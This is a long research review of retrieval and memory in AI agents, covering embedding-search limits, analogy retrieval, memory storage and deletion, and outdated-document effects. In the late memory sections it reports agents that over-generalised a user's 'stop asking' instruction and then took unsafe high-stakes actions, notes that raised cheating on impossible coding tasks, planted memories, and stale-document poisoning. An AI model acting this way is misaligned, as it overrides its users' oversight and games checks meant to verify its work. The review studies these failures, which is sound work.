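An embedding search computes a vector, or embedding, for every stored text before any question arrives. A query encoder then computes a vector for each question, and only this vector changes between searches. The same vector therefore summarizes a stored text whatever decision the text later has to support.

Such a summary can lose a fact that matters in trade secret disputes like HYPO's. Suppose two case records have the same wording, except that the customers in one agreed to keep the secret and the customers in the other did not. That difference can decide who wins, but the records are otherwise so similar that their embeddings will probably be close together, and either might come first in a search. A lawyer using an ordinary embedding search can't give that difference more weight and can only reword the question.

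### What a single vector can represent

There is also a mathematical limit on the results that such a search can return. A library of 1,000 cases contains 499,500 pairs, and a future question might need any one of them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if the vectors are too short, some combinations can never come out on top, however well the developers train the model. Suppose that for every combination of k texts out of n, some question must score those k above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. Then

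C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of combinations, d is the number of entries in each vector, and all vectors have length 1.

The proof compares the questions for two different combinations of texts. The first combination contains a text i that the second lacks, and the second contains a text j that the first lacks. Text i must score 2γ higher than text j for the first question and 2γ lower for the second, which is possible only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of these balls can fit.

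With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the right side is 11ᵈ. Returning any pair from 1,000 texts then takes at least 6 dimensions, because there are 499,500 pairs and 11⁵ is only 161,051. Returning any 1,000 texts from ten million takes at least 4,257 dimensions, more than the largest embeddings used in research have. But an agent usually needs only a few records, and by the same formula, returning any four cases from a million takes at least 22 dimensions. These are minimums, and the real requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the vectors freely, with no text to represent, returning every pair from 100 texts took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula gives 4.

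They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what invented people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?". Each question has exactly two right texts. Leading embedding models struggled to find 20% of the right texts in their top 100 results. In a smaller version with 46 texts, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right texts in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when it was given all 46 texts and all 1,000 questions in one prompt.

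The limit on dimensions can't explain the failure on the small version. When the vectors were adjusted freely, 12 dimensions were enough for its 46 texts, and the embedding models had at least 1,024. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause in 20 collections of texts and questions. They left the stored vectors unchanged and computed, for each question, a vector that would retrieve as many of the right texts as possible. This requires knowing the right answers, so it can't be used for real searches, but it shows how well a query could do with the stored vectors. On nearly all the collections, the computed vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right texts, while real query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

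So the right texts were usually in places where a search could find them, but the encoder put the question in the wrong place. Extra training helped with the training questions and very little with new ones:

| Collection | Model | Right texts found, training questions | Right texts found, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | DistilBERT, one vector per text | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| BRIGHT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one vector per text | 98.2% | 24.5% |
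| LIMIT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one vector per text | 100% | 6.8% |
| LIMIT | GTE-ModernColBERT, many vectors per text | 100% | **99.8%** |

BRIGHT is the closer parallel to case retrieval because its correct texts often share few words with the question. One of its tasks is to find programming problems that need the same technique as a given problem. Wikum and colleagues also prove that, for one artificial task, a small network could place every question perfectly, yet a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to beat chance. Real libraries may be easier than that task, but the result shows that a good index does not guarantee a trainable search.

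The model in the last row keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment and matches each part of the question with the closest part of the text. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether one longer vector could do the same. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) then constructed ranking problems that a set of vectors of manageable size can handle, but for which a single vector would have to grow exponentially. On their test, ANDOR, training improved the multi-vector models substantially but the single-vector models only marginally.

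Keyword search also came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", keyword search's score fell by 89%, while the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%. LIMIT's queries are only about who likes what, so a method can succeed by matching words, but a useful precedent may share neither words nor topic with the target problem.

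### Finding stories with the same moral

In the 1990s, Gentner and colleagues found that shared characters reminded people of an old story far more often than a shared plot did. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on language models in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. They used 872 short stories, each illustrating a proverb, and counted two stories as analogous if they shared a proverb. In one analogous pair, a business owner tearfully recalls early struggles that were worth it, and a young presenter in a village grows stronger with every obstacle. The wrong candidates included stories that resembled the original on the surface but had a different moral.

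GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rated 20 candidates for each story on a scale from 0 to 10. Their mean average precision, which is 1 when every true analogy ranks above every false one, was about 0.82. Ranking by the cosine similarity of the stories' vectors gave 0.32. Two small Llama models that also rated the candidates got about 0.35. They ranked the better of two candidates first slightly less than half the time, so scores of 0.32 to 0.35 are probably close to guessing.

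The comparison somewhat overstates the weakness of embedding search. McGovern and colleagues took their vectors from inside Llama 3, which was not trained for search, and the candidate sets may have differed between the methods. Still, the gap is large, and training a small network on the same vectors raised the score only to 0.35.

In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine language models with the detailed matching that Forbus and Gentner had used in MAC/FAC. That kind of matching needs a structured description of each story, which people used to write by hand. In their program, YARN, a language model splits each story into events and labels them in more general terms. For example, it labels "Johnny had too many projects" as a workload, a struggle and the main event of the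 story. YARN then pairs the events of two stories one to one and scores the match, so a worker's overload can be matched with the end of somebody else's relationship. The general labels consistently improved YARN's results, which matched or beat those of language models that compared the stories directly. The remaining errors came partly from labels that were too general or too specific, and partly from causes that the stories left unstated.

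Language models can also suggest analogies from their own knowledge. In *Past Meets Present*, Li, Yuan and colleagues asked models for historical events analogous to a given one. The models showed good potential and did better when they reviewed their own suggestions. This works for famous events, but a system has to search a company's private records before a model can draw analogies from them.

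### Accepting too many analogies

Finding a possible analogy is less useful if the model also accepts bad ones. In *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) gave 199 business students and eight language models two stories, followed by a business problem that only one of the stories fitted. The tumour story, in which rays converge, fitted a factory problem. A story about dolphins fitted a personnel problem because both involved survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the survivors.

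After a hint that one of the stories might help, the students solved the factory problem 9% of the time and the personnel problem 37% of the time. Models trained to reason before answering solved 60% to 80%. The students used only 20% to 40% of the analogies that fitted, but 70% to 75% of those they used were right. The models missed almost none of the good analogies but accepted more false ones than the students did, although with a hint the reasoning models came close to the students' precision. The models' mistaken solutions were coherent, which makes them harder to catch.

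The models in this study ranged from GPT-4 to o3-mini, and newer ones probably make fewer false matches. Both stories were already in the prompt, so the models did not have to search for them, which is the hard part of retrieval. Together with the embedding results, this suggests that models reverse the human pattern only for material already in the prompt. An agent with a large library still depends on a search that may never return the useful case.

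Many systems therefore retrieve more texts than they need and have a second model rank them. As in MAC/FAC, a good case that the first stage drops is lost. Retrieving more texts reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, single-vector searches still fell short of what the index allowed when they returned 100 texts. A language model could avoid the search by reading the whole library, which worked for Gemini with 46 short texts. But reading all 16,000 of CASSIOPEE's engine reports for every question would bring back swamping.

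### Can a model adapt the wrong case?

A language model can rewrite almost any solution, but it first has to recognize which differences between two cases matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested this on legal cases described by factors, as in CATO. Reasoning models were good at listing the differences. They were 65% to 92% accurate at judging how the broader legal questions in a factor hierarchy supported a distinction. Their accuracy fell to between 11% and 34% when they had to combine these steps to identify the significant distinctions. They also reasoned longer when they got the answer wrong.

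These were 2025 models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the order of difficulty matters for reuse, because a model can list every difference correctly and still keep the part of the old solution that the important difference rules out. The test was also easier than practice in one respect, because people had already identified the factors. With an ordinary case record, the model has to find them too, and IBP's accuracy dropped by about 20 points when a program identified the factors instead of people.

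In *CBR-RAG*, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) added similar past questions, with their answers and supporting legal text, to prompts about Australian law. This significantly improved the answers, as measured by how close their embeddings were to those of reference answers. However, an answer with the right legal vocabulary and the wrong conclusion could score well, so this measure is poorly suited to detecting a similarity mismatch.

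### Memento: learning which cases help

A system that records whether its answers were right can learn which cases to retrieve. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this for research questions. One language model, GPT-4.1, divides the question into smaller tasks, and another carries them out with tools such as web search. Afterwards, Memento stores the question, the plan and whether the answer was right. A case therefore contains a method for finding an answer, much as in the derivational reuse that Aamodt and Plaza described.

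The simpler version of Memento retrieves the cases whose questions have the most similar embeddings. The other version trains a small neural network, Q(s, c), to estimate the probability that the agent will succeed on question s if it retrieves case c. After each attempt, the system records r = 1 for success or r = 0 for failure, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

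Suppose the network gives a case an 80% chance of helping the agent to succeed. If the agent succeeds, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If it fails, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the network lowers its estimate for similar combinations. In theory, the best policy chooses case c from the library M with probability

μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′)/α)

where the sum runs over all the cases c′ and α controls how much the agent experiments. With two cases rated 0.8 and 0.6, the better one gets an 88% chance when α is 0.1 and a 55% chance when α is 1. In practice, Memento simply takes the cases with the highest Q.

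Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on seven sets of questions that require web research. They scored its answers with another language model, which compared them with the known answers. Retrieving a single case gave most of the benefit:

| Cases retrieved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 72.2 | 77.9 | 78.1 | **78.5** | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

The paper concludes that a small, well-chosen set of cases works best. Its table supports a weaker conclusion, that cases beyond the first few require more computation and add almost no benefit, because the results with 4 cases and with 32 differ by only 0.4 points.

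The evidence for the learned ranking comes from five rounds of practice on these questions. The last column shows how much each version improved.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65 | 84.47 | 5.82 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 | 5.01 |
| Cases chosen by learned Q | 80.46 | **85.44** | 4.98 |

The learned ranking beat similarity in every round, but never by more than about one point. The version without cases improved slightly more than the others, so the rise over the rounds is not evidence that the agent was learning from its cases. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues report much larger benefits from the case memory: 8.2 points on the same seven sets, 5.3 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 7.0 on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions). They don't reconcile the 8.2 points with the gain of about one point in the fifth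 round.

Memento also did well on GAIA, a test of tasks that can take up to 50 steps. It scored 87.9% on the public questions, counting the best of three attempts. It scored 79.4% on the hidden test questions, using only cases saved from the public ones.

Memento and Déjà Vu are both designed to retrieve the most useful case, but they need different knowledge to do it. Déjà Vu's handwritten adaptation knowledge let it assess how useful a case would be even if it had never used that case. Memento needs a history of attempts with reliable results, and Zhou and colleagues had about 3,000 questions with known answers. A hospital or a court would wait much longer for that many outcomes, and some would never be clear.

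Q also predicts success, not how much a case helps. If a question is easy, every case will appear to lead to success. This does no harm when the agent is choosing between cases for the same question, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. But the agent can't tell from Q whether it would do better with no case at all. And when it retrieves four cases at once and succeeds, it can't tell which of them helped.

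In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) use records of past tool use to train the model itself, instead of choosing a case for each problem. Training rewards the model for avoiding the kinds of mistake found in the records and for reasoning at length only on hard problems. Accuracy rose by up to 5.85 points. However, deleting a bad record after training does not correct the model.

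### How much mismatch remains

Relying on ordinary similarity more than doubled the total solving time in Déjà Vu, but in Memento, ranking by similarity instead of by learned benefit lowered the score by a point or less. Memento's cases even helped with unfamiliar kinds of question, adding 4.7 to 9.6 points when Zhou and colleagues filled the library from four of the question sets and tested the agent on the other three. A language model can evidently make some use of a case that is far from ideal.

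However, search plans are unusually safe to reuse. "Find the director first, then look up the birthplace" works for thousands of films, and if one step doesn't fit, the agent can search again. With an antibiotic or a legal precedent, a single difference between the old case and the new one can make the choice wrong, and the factor tests suggest that models are least reliable at identifying which difference matters. Memento's results are therefore much stronger evidence for reusing methods than for reusing conclusions.

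Retrieval also did net harm in one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons. Giving a model live web search and other tools lowered its score on the seven research sets from 62.8 to 60.7, though the same change raised its SimpleQA score from 21.5 to 84.8. They suspect that many of the research questions were already in the model's training data, so the search results were mostly a distraction.

Similarity mismatch remains almost as much of a problem in the search itself, where embeddings still favour cases that share a topic over cases that share a structure. It does less harm if a strong model then compares the retrieved cases and can test the result. The smaller Llama models could not make that comparison at all, so switching to a cheaper model may bring the old failure back even if the library and the search stay the same.

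## Agents that reuse their own records

Memento learned from questions with known answers, but an agent working in a hospital or an office usually has no known answers to learn from. The agent saves a record of what it did and later retrieves it as a guide, often when no one has checked the work.

### Writing, retrieving and deleting experience

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an agent can write to its memory. It can keep the full log of a task, save a critique or correction of that log, or condense several similar logs into a general rule. A model infers the critiques and rules, so they can be wrong even when the logs are accurate.

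*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes reusable records after each task. It searches the task's log for signs of failure, such as a timeout or an endless loop, and generates a rule for avoiding that failure. It also turns operations that have repeatedly succeeded into templates. The rules and templates are plain text, so other agents can use them too, and any mistakes in them can pass to those agents.

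Agents retrieve these records by similarity, and many never delete any. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a 2026 review of agents for the physical world, reports that neither Voyager nor ASPIRE has a step for removing programs from its library. ASPIRE checks a program only once, when admitting it. Memento also keeps every case, as Stocker (2026) points out in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*.

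Suppose a hospital asks its agent how many patients had pneumonia last year. The agent generates code that counts admissions, so anyone admitted twice is counted twice. The code runs without an error message, and the agent saves it. When someone later asks about asthma, the agent retrieves this record and adapts the code, including the double counting, so two records now support the mistake. A language model can carry the mistake into almost any question about counting patients, whereas the estate agent's program could spread an inflated valuation only to houses covered by its adaptation rules.

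### Storing everything or only what worked

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such mistakes matter. It tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Agent | Task | Tasks attempted | Records at the start | Records retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | generates code to answer clinicians' questions about health records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
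| AgentDriver | predicts a car's path over the next few seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | identifies attacks in the traffic of internet-connected devices | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

Each agent worked through its tasks under each of four storage rules. Depending on the rule, it added nothing to its starting records, every result, only results that a language model approved, or only results that matched the known answer. The last rule stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

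| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only verified successes | **38.9%** | **50.9%** | **63.3%** |

The health records and driving agents did worse when they stored every new record than when they stored none. Storing only the records the model approved nearly doubled accuracy on health records, although approval meant only that the model had judged the task finished. With the same kind of filter, the driving agent did worse than it had with only its original 180 records. All three agents did best when they stored only records verified against an answer key, but a real reviewer would miss some errors.

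Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following". For the health-record agent, they compared outputs using software for detecting plagiarized code. The correlation doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers.

A further test on the driving agent is better evidence. The researchers let it retrieve the same records but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. Its performance improved at once, so errors in the records had been causing errors in new paths. When the agent stored every record, or every record a model approved, the gap in performance between using its own paths and using the correct ones grew as it worked. When it stored only verified records, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with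 its own paths than with the correct ones.

### Which records to delete

Xiong and colleagues then tested two rules for deletion. One removes records that the agent has seldom retrieved lately. The other removes records that have led to poor results, once the agent has retrieved them at least five times. For verified health-record answers, the threshold was an average score of 0.7. If the agent retrieved a record for six questions and answered four correctly, the record would average 0.67 and be deleted. The second rule can delete a useful record because the agent happened to retrieve it for hard questions.

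The next table shows accuracy with verified storage, and the number of records left at the end.

| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Seldom retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | **51.8%** (846) | **67.7%** (755) |
| Both rules | **42.9%** (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

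Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents, but only because the scores were reliable. Unreliable scoring can cause good records to be deleted as well as bad ones to be added. When a language model did the scoring, the same deletion rule reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% on network intrusion and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving.

The results of deleting seldom-retrieved records differ sharply from the older results. In Smyth and Keane's property program, deleting cases that saved little time reduced competence by a fifth. A comparable rule deleted 70% of the health-record agent's records without reducing its accuracy. A language model can attempt a question without the deleted record, and many of the remaining records were probably similar to the deleted ones. But average accuracy could hide the loss of the ability to answer a rare kind of question, which Smyth and Keane's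 measure of competence was designed to detect.

To see what happens when the work changes, the researchers sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three clusters and gave the agents one cluster at a time. The agents generally performed about as well as they had with mixed tasks. For health records, deleting only records with poor results worked less well than applying both rules, perhaps because records from an earlier cluster stayed in the library after they were no longer useful. The right answers stayed the same throughout the test, so it doesn't cover records that events have made wrong.

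### How a wrong lesson survives deletion

A bad lesson is harder to remove than a bad record, because the agent may already have acted on the lesson. Suppose a household robot's memory contains the lesson "search the drawers first". The robot does so on every task, and many of the tasks succeed anyway. If its owner then deletes the lesson, the logs still contain successful tasks that began with searching the drawers, so a model that summarizes the logs may well infer the same lesson again.

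In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction". Deleting a lesson doesn't change the logs it influenced or any lessons already drawn from those logs. Leake's work on provenance suggests remedying this by tracing everything that depends on the deleted item. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. But this would require links from each lesson to every log made while it was in the prompt, and from those logs to any lessons later drawn from them.

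Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in their own agents' histories. They flagged a lesson if success was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were flagged more often than other lessons, and the largest gap was 55 points. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of inherited error, because agents may have retrieved those lessons for harder tasks.

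Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the logs and discards the lessons. For each new task, the agent can use similar logs as they are, or generate temporary guidance from them: patterns to imitate, an overall plan, or warnings based on failures. It chooses the option with the highest score:

score = average past reward + c√(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar past tasks the agent consults, and n is the number on which it used that option. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, and each reward includes a small penalty if generating the guidance took an extra call to the model. The second term raises the score of options the agent has seldom tried. In the paper's worked example, N is 10 and c is 0.5. Warnings have an average reward of 0.65 from two uses, so they score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. Patterns have an average of 0.10 from four uses and score 0.48, so the agent generates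 warnings.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in text simulations of household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Three models each did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then tasks they had not practised. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models. Reflexion is an older method in which an agent saves a critique of its attempts.

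| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Lessons only | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| Logs and lessons | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Reflexion | 77.3% | 47.5% | 33.7% |
| Anti-Persistence | **82.7%** | **51.2%** | **45.8%** |

Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Gemma 4, the model that did best without memory. Reflexion scored 98.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence, and keeping both logs and lessons scored 56.3% on ScienceWorld, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. The advantage also depended on the settings. When older outcomes were no longer given less weight in choosing an option, Qwen3-Coder-Next's WebShop score fell from 54.0% to 48.7%, below the 50.7% it scored with plain logs.

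A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. Keeping it lowered the success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama 4 Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Discarding guidance does not fully end the cycle, because even temporary guidance affects the actions in the log.

It also throws away good lessons. On 30 everyday-app tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is a single task, so here the correct lessons helped far more than the wrong ones hurt. Screening lessons before storing them also raised the lessons-only design's WebShop score from 38.7% to 46.0%. But screened lessons can still lower performance. Adding them to Anti-Persistence reduced its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

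### Damage from repeated rewriting

Many agents rewrite their notes after every task to combine new experience with old. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this practice on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, given the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles.

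The fall from 100% overstates the damage, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model solved, and it would not solve them all on every attempt. They also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when updating its notes.

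| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but edited none | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original logs | **76.6%** |

Rewriting did damage, and so did showing the model its old notes, because their mistakes could carry over into new ones. Deletion helped, as it had for Xiong and colleagues' agents. In the shopping simulation, removing just one stored procedure raised the success rate, because that procedure had kept sending the agent to the next page of results instead of to the "buy" button.

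Newer models have the same problem when they manage their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started.

But rewritten notes sometimes work better than the original logs. On the app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one kind of rewritten notes and at most 70% with logs. Logs also grow until they no longer fit in a prompt. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a strict memory limit had a final recall of 14% without rewriting and 76% with it. An agent could keep the logs outside the prompt and link each note to its sources. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a system that follows such links to recover the earlier cases behind a note before editing it.

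### Notes that are too broad

When an agent condenses a log, it can drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Memory Trap* with routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent then saved a note, typically writing that the user does not want to confirm actions. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

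The researchers later gave the same models simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a large payment run, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took an unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus. With the original transcripts instead, it was 10% to 60%, so keeping the transcripts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

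Liang and colleagues put the memory into every prompt, including for tasks where a search might not have retrieved it, so the percentages measure the harm once it is in the prompt, not how often a search would retrieve it in ordinary use. Some models were much less affected than others. In another of their tests, notes from legitimate software repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks from 29% to 74%, but barely changed Claude Fable 5's.

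Every instruction in these experiments was harmless when the user gave it, but an adversary can also plant memories in an agent's store.

### Too many memories to choose from

A large memory can cause errors even if every record in it is sound. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to select the right skill, a stored procedure for a type of task. With 16 to 32 skills to choose from, they chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy delayed the decline.

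*SkillZip* (2026) extends the comparison to 100,000 skills. An existing search method ranked the right skill first 72.1% of the time with 200 skills, but 41.8% of the time with 100,000. It increasingly returned a skill on the right topic that did something else. SkillZip's own method, which ranks sections of skills separately, lost less accuracy and took about a quarter of a second per search at the largest size. The main problem here is choosing the wrong record, whereas swamping slowed the older programs down.

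Small libraries can cause a different problem. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance fell when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30. In most of the failed runs, the agent used no skill. The added skills were random, so they were probably easier to tell apart than the near-duplicates in a large library.

Retrieving more logs does not always help. With Anti-Persistence, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks when it retrieved one log, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten.

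Maintenance can prevent much of this decline. *SkillOps* (2026) tested a system that removes damaged skills before any search. The researchers increased the library from 200 to 2,000 skills and the level of damage from 15% to 90%. The system still succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. Size and damage increased together, so the test doesn't show how much maintenance would have helped a large library of sound skills.

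### When a record displaces a good answer

Deleting a case does less harm to an agent that can answer without memory than it did to a pure case-based reasoner. But keeping a case that doesn't fit does more harm, because the agent can follow it and get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly on its own.

Yin and Leake found this on a small scale. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a second attempt at questions it had missed, and stored only the cases it eventually got right. With these cases in memory, it correctly answered 23 history questions it had missed without memory. Its total rose by only 11, so it must have missed 12 it had previously answered correctly.

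Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied such losses in *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, using only records that had been correct when stored. In one test, Qwen3.8-27B answered factual questions with the Mem0 memory system. Memory raised accuracy from 68.0% to 85.3% when the old answer still applied, and lowered it from 71.3% to 62.6% when the new question looked similar but needed a different answer. On these similar-looking questions, memory turned 11.6% of answers from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right.

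By these figures, memory adds 17.3 points on one kind of question and loses 8.7 on the other, misleading kind. It therefore improves the overall score as long as fewer than about two thirds of questions (17.3/26.0) are misleading. On a set of causal reasoning questions, the same calculation gives a limit of 57%. Both limits are high, but the calculation treats every error as equally serious.

The harm was greatest when the record and the new question partly overlapped. Records that had little in common with the question had little influence, and those that matched it almost completely were usually right. A rule that discards the least similar records would therefore miss many of the harmful ones.

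Tang and colleagues' remedy, MemTrim, breaks each record into separate facts and marks which of them the old answer depended on. If one of those facts differs in the new question, the system withholds the old answer but can still pass on other useful information from the record. This reduced the errors while preserving the benefit of memory where the old answer applied. CASEY made a similar check against a model of the heart, whereas MemTrim relies on a language model to extract the relevant facts from ordinary text. MemTrim can't detect a difference that appears in neither the record nor the question.

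## How language models treat outdated evidence

Outdated documents can also mislead a model, even if they were accurate when written. To use such a document safely, a model has to identify its date, work out whether it still applies, and answer accordingly. Several groups tested these abilities in 2026 and found that models that manage one step often fail at the next.

### Overturning a correct answer

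Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but guidelines later withdrew or narrowed that advice. For each reversal, the researchers prepared a question and two short documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one the old answer.

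They first asked each model the question without a document. They then added the outdated document and calculated

share overturned = correct answers that became wrong / answers that were correct without a document

This leaves out questions that the model would have answered incorrectly anyway. In the main test of the Qwen and Llama models, the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

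| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | **91%** | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without help, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Its results in software and platform policy are each based on fewer than 20 questions.

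In one prompt, Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow the outdated document and called it the "most current" one, which partly explains why models followed it. They don't state which wording they used for GPT-5.5, so its 89% may have the same explanation. When they tested two smaller models without the instruction or the label, outdated medical documents still overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Adding only the instruction raised these figures to 66% and 75%.

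The models also followed current documents. When the researchers gave six Qwen and Llama models current medical documents, the models kept all their correct answers and corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly without documents and all 87 with current ones. With outdated ones, it kept only 6 of its 64 correct answers.

### A publication date is not an expiry date

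A guideline from 2015 may still be in force when one from 2022 is not. To test whether models could tell if a document was still valid, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources gave the date of the change. They gave the model the same old document, question and answer options each time, and changed only the date on which it was supposed to be answering. A model that recognized when the document was valid would give the old answer for the date before the change and the new answer for the date after it. The table shows how many percentage points the share of old answers fell between the two dates, with 100 being a perfect score.

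| Model | Dates only | Date of change stated in a sentence | Date of change stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | **100** | **100** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | **100** |

The larger models could evidently compare two dates and act on the result. They scored low when given only dates partly because a document can't include notice of its later withdrawal. A doctor who hadn't heard of the change couldn't have learned of it from the old guideline either.

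A model can label a document as outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, though it also wrongly gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Yet when the researchers told it to follow the outdated documents, it abandoned the right answer on 35 of the 53 questions they examined. Qwen2.5-7B labelled most of the outdated documents "uncertain" and was no more cautious in its answers.

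### When both versions reach the model

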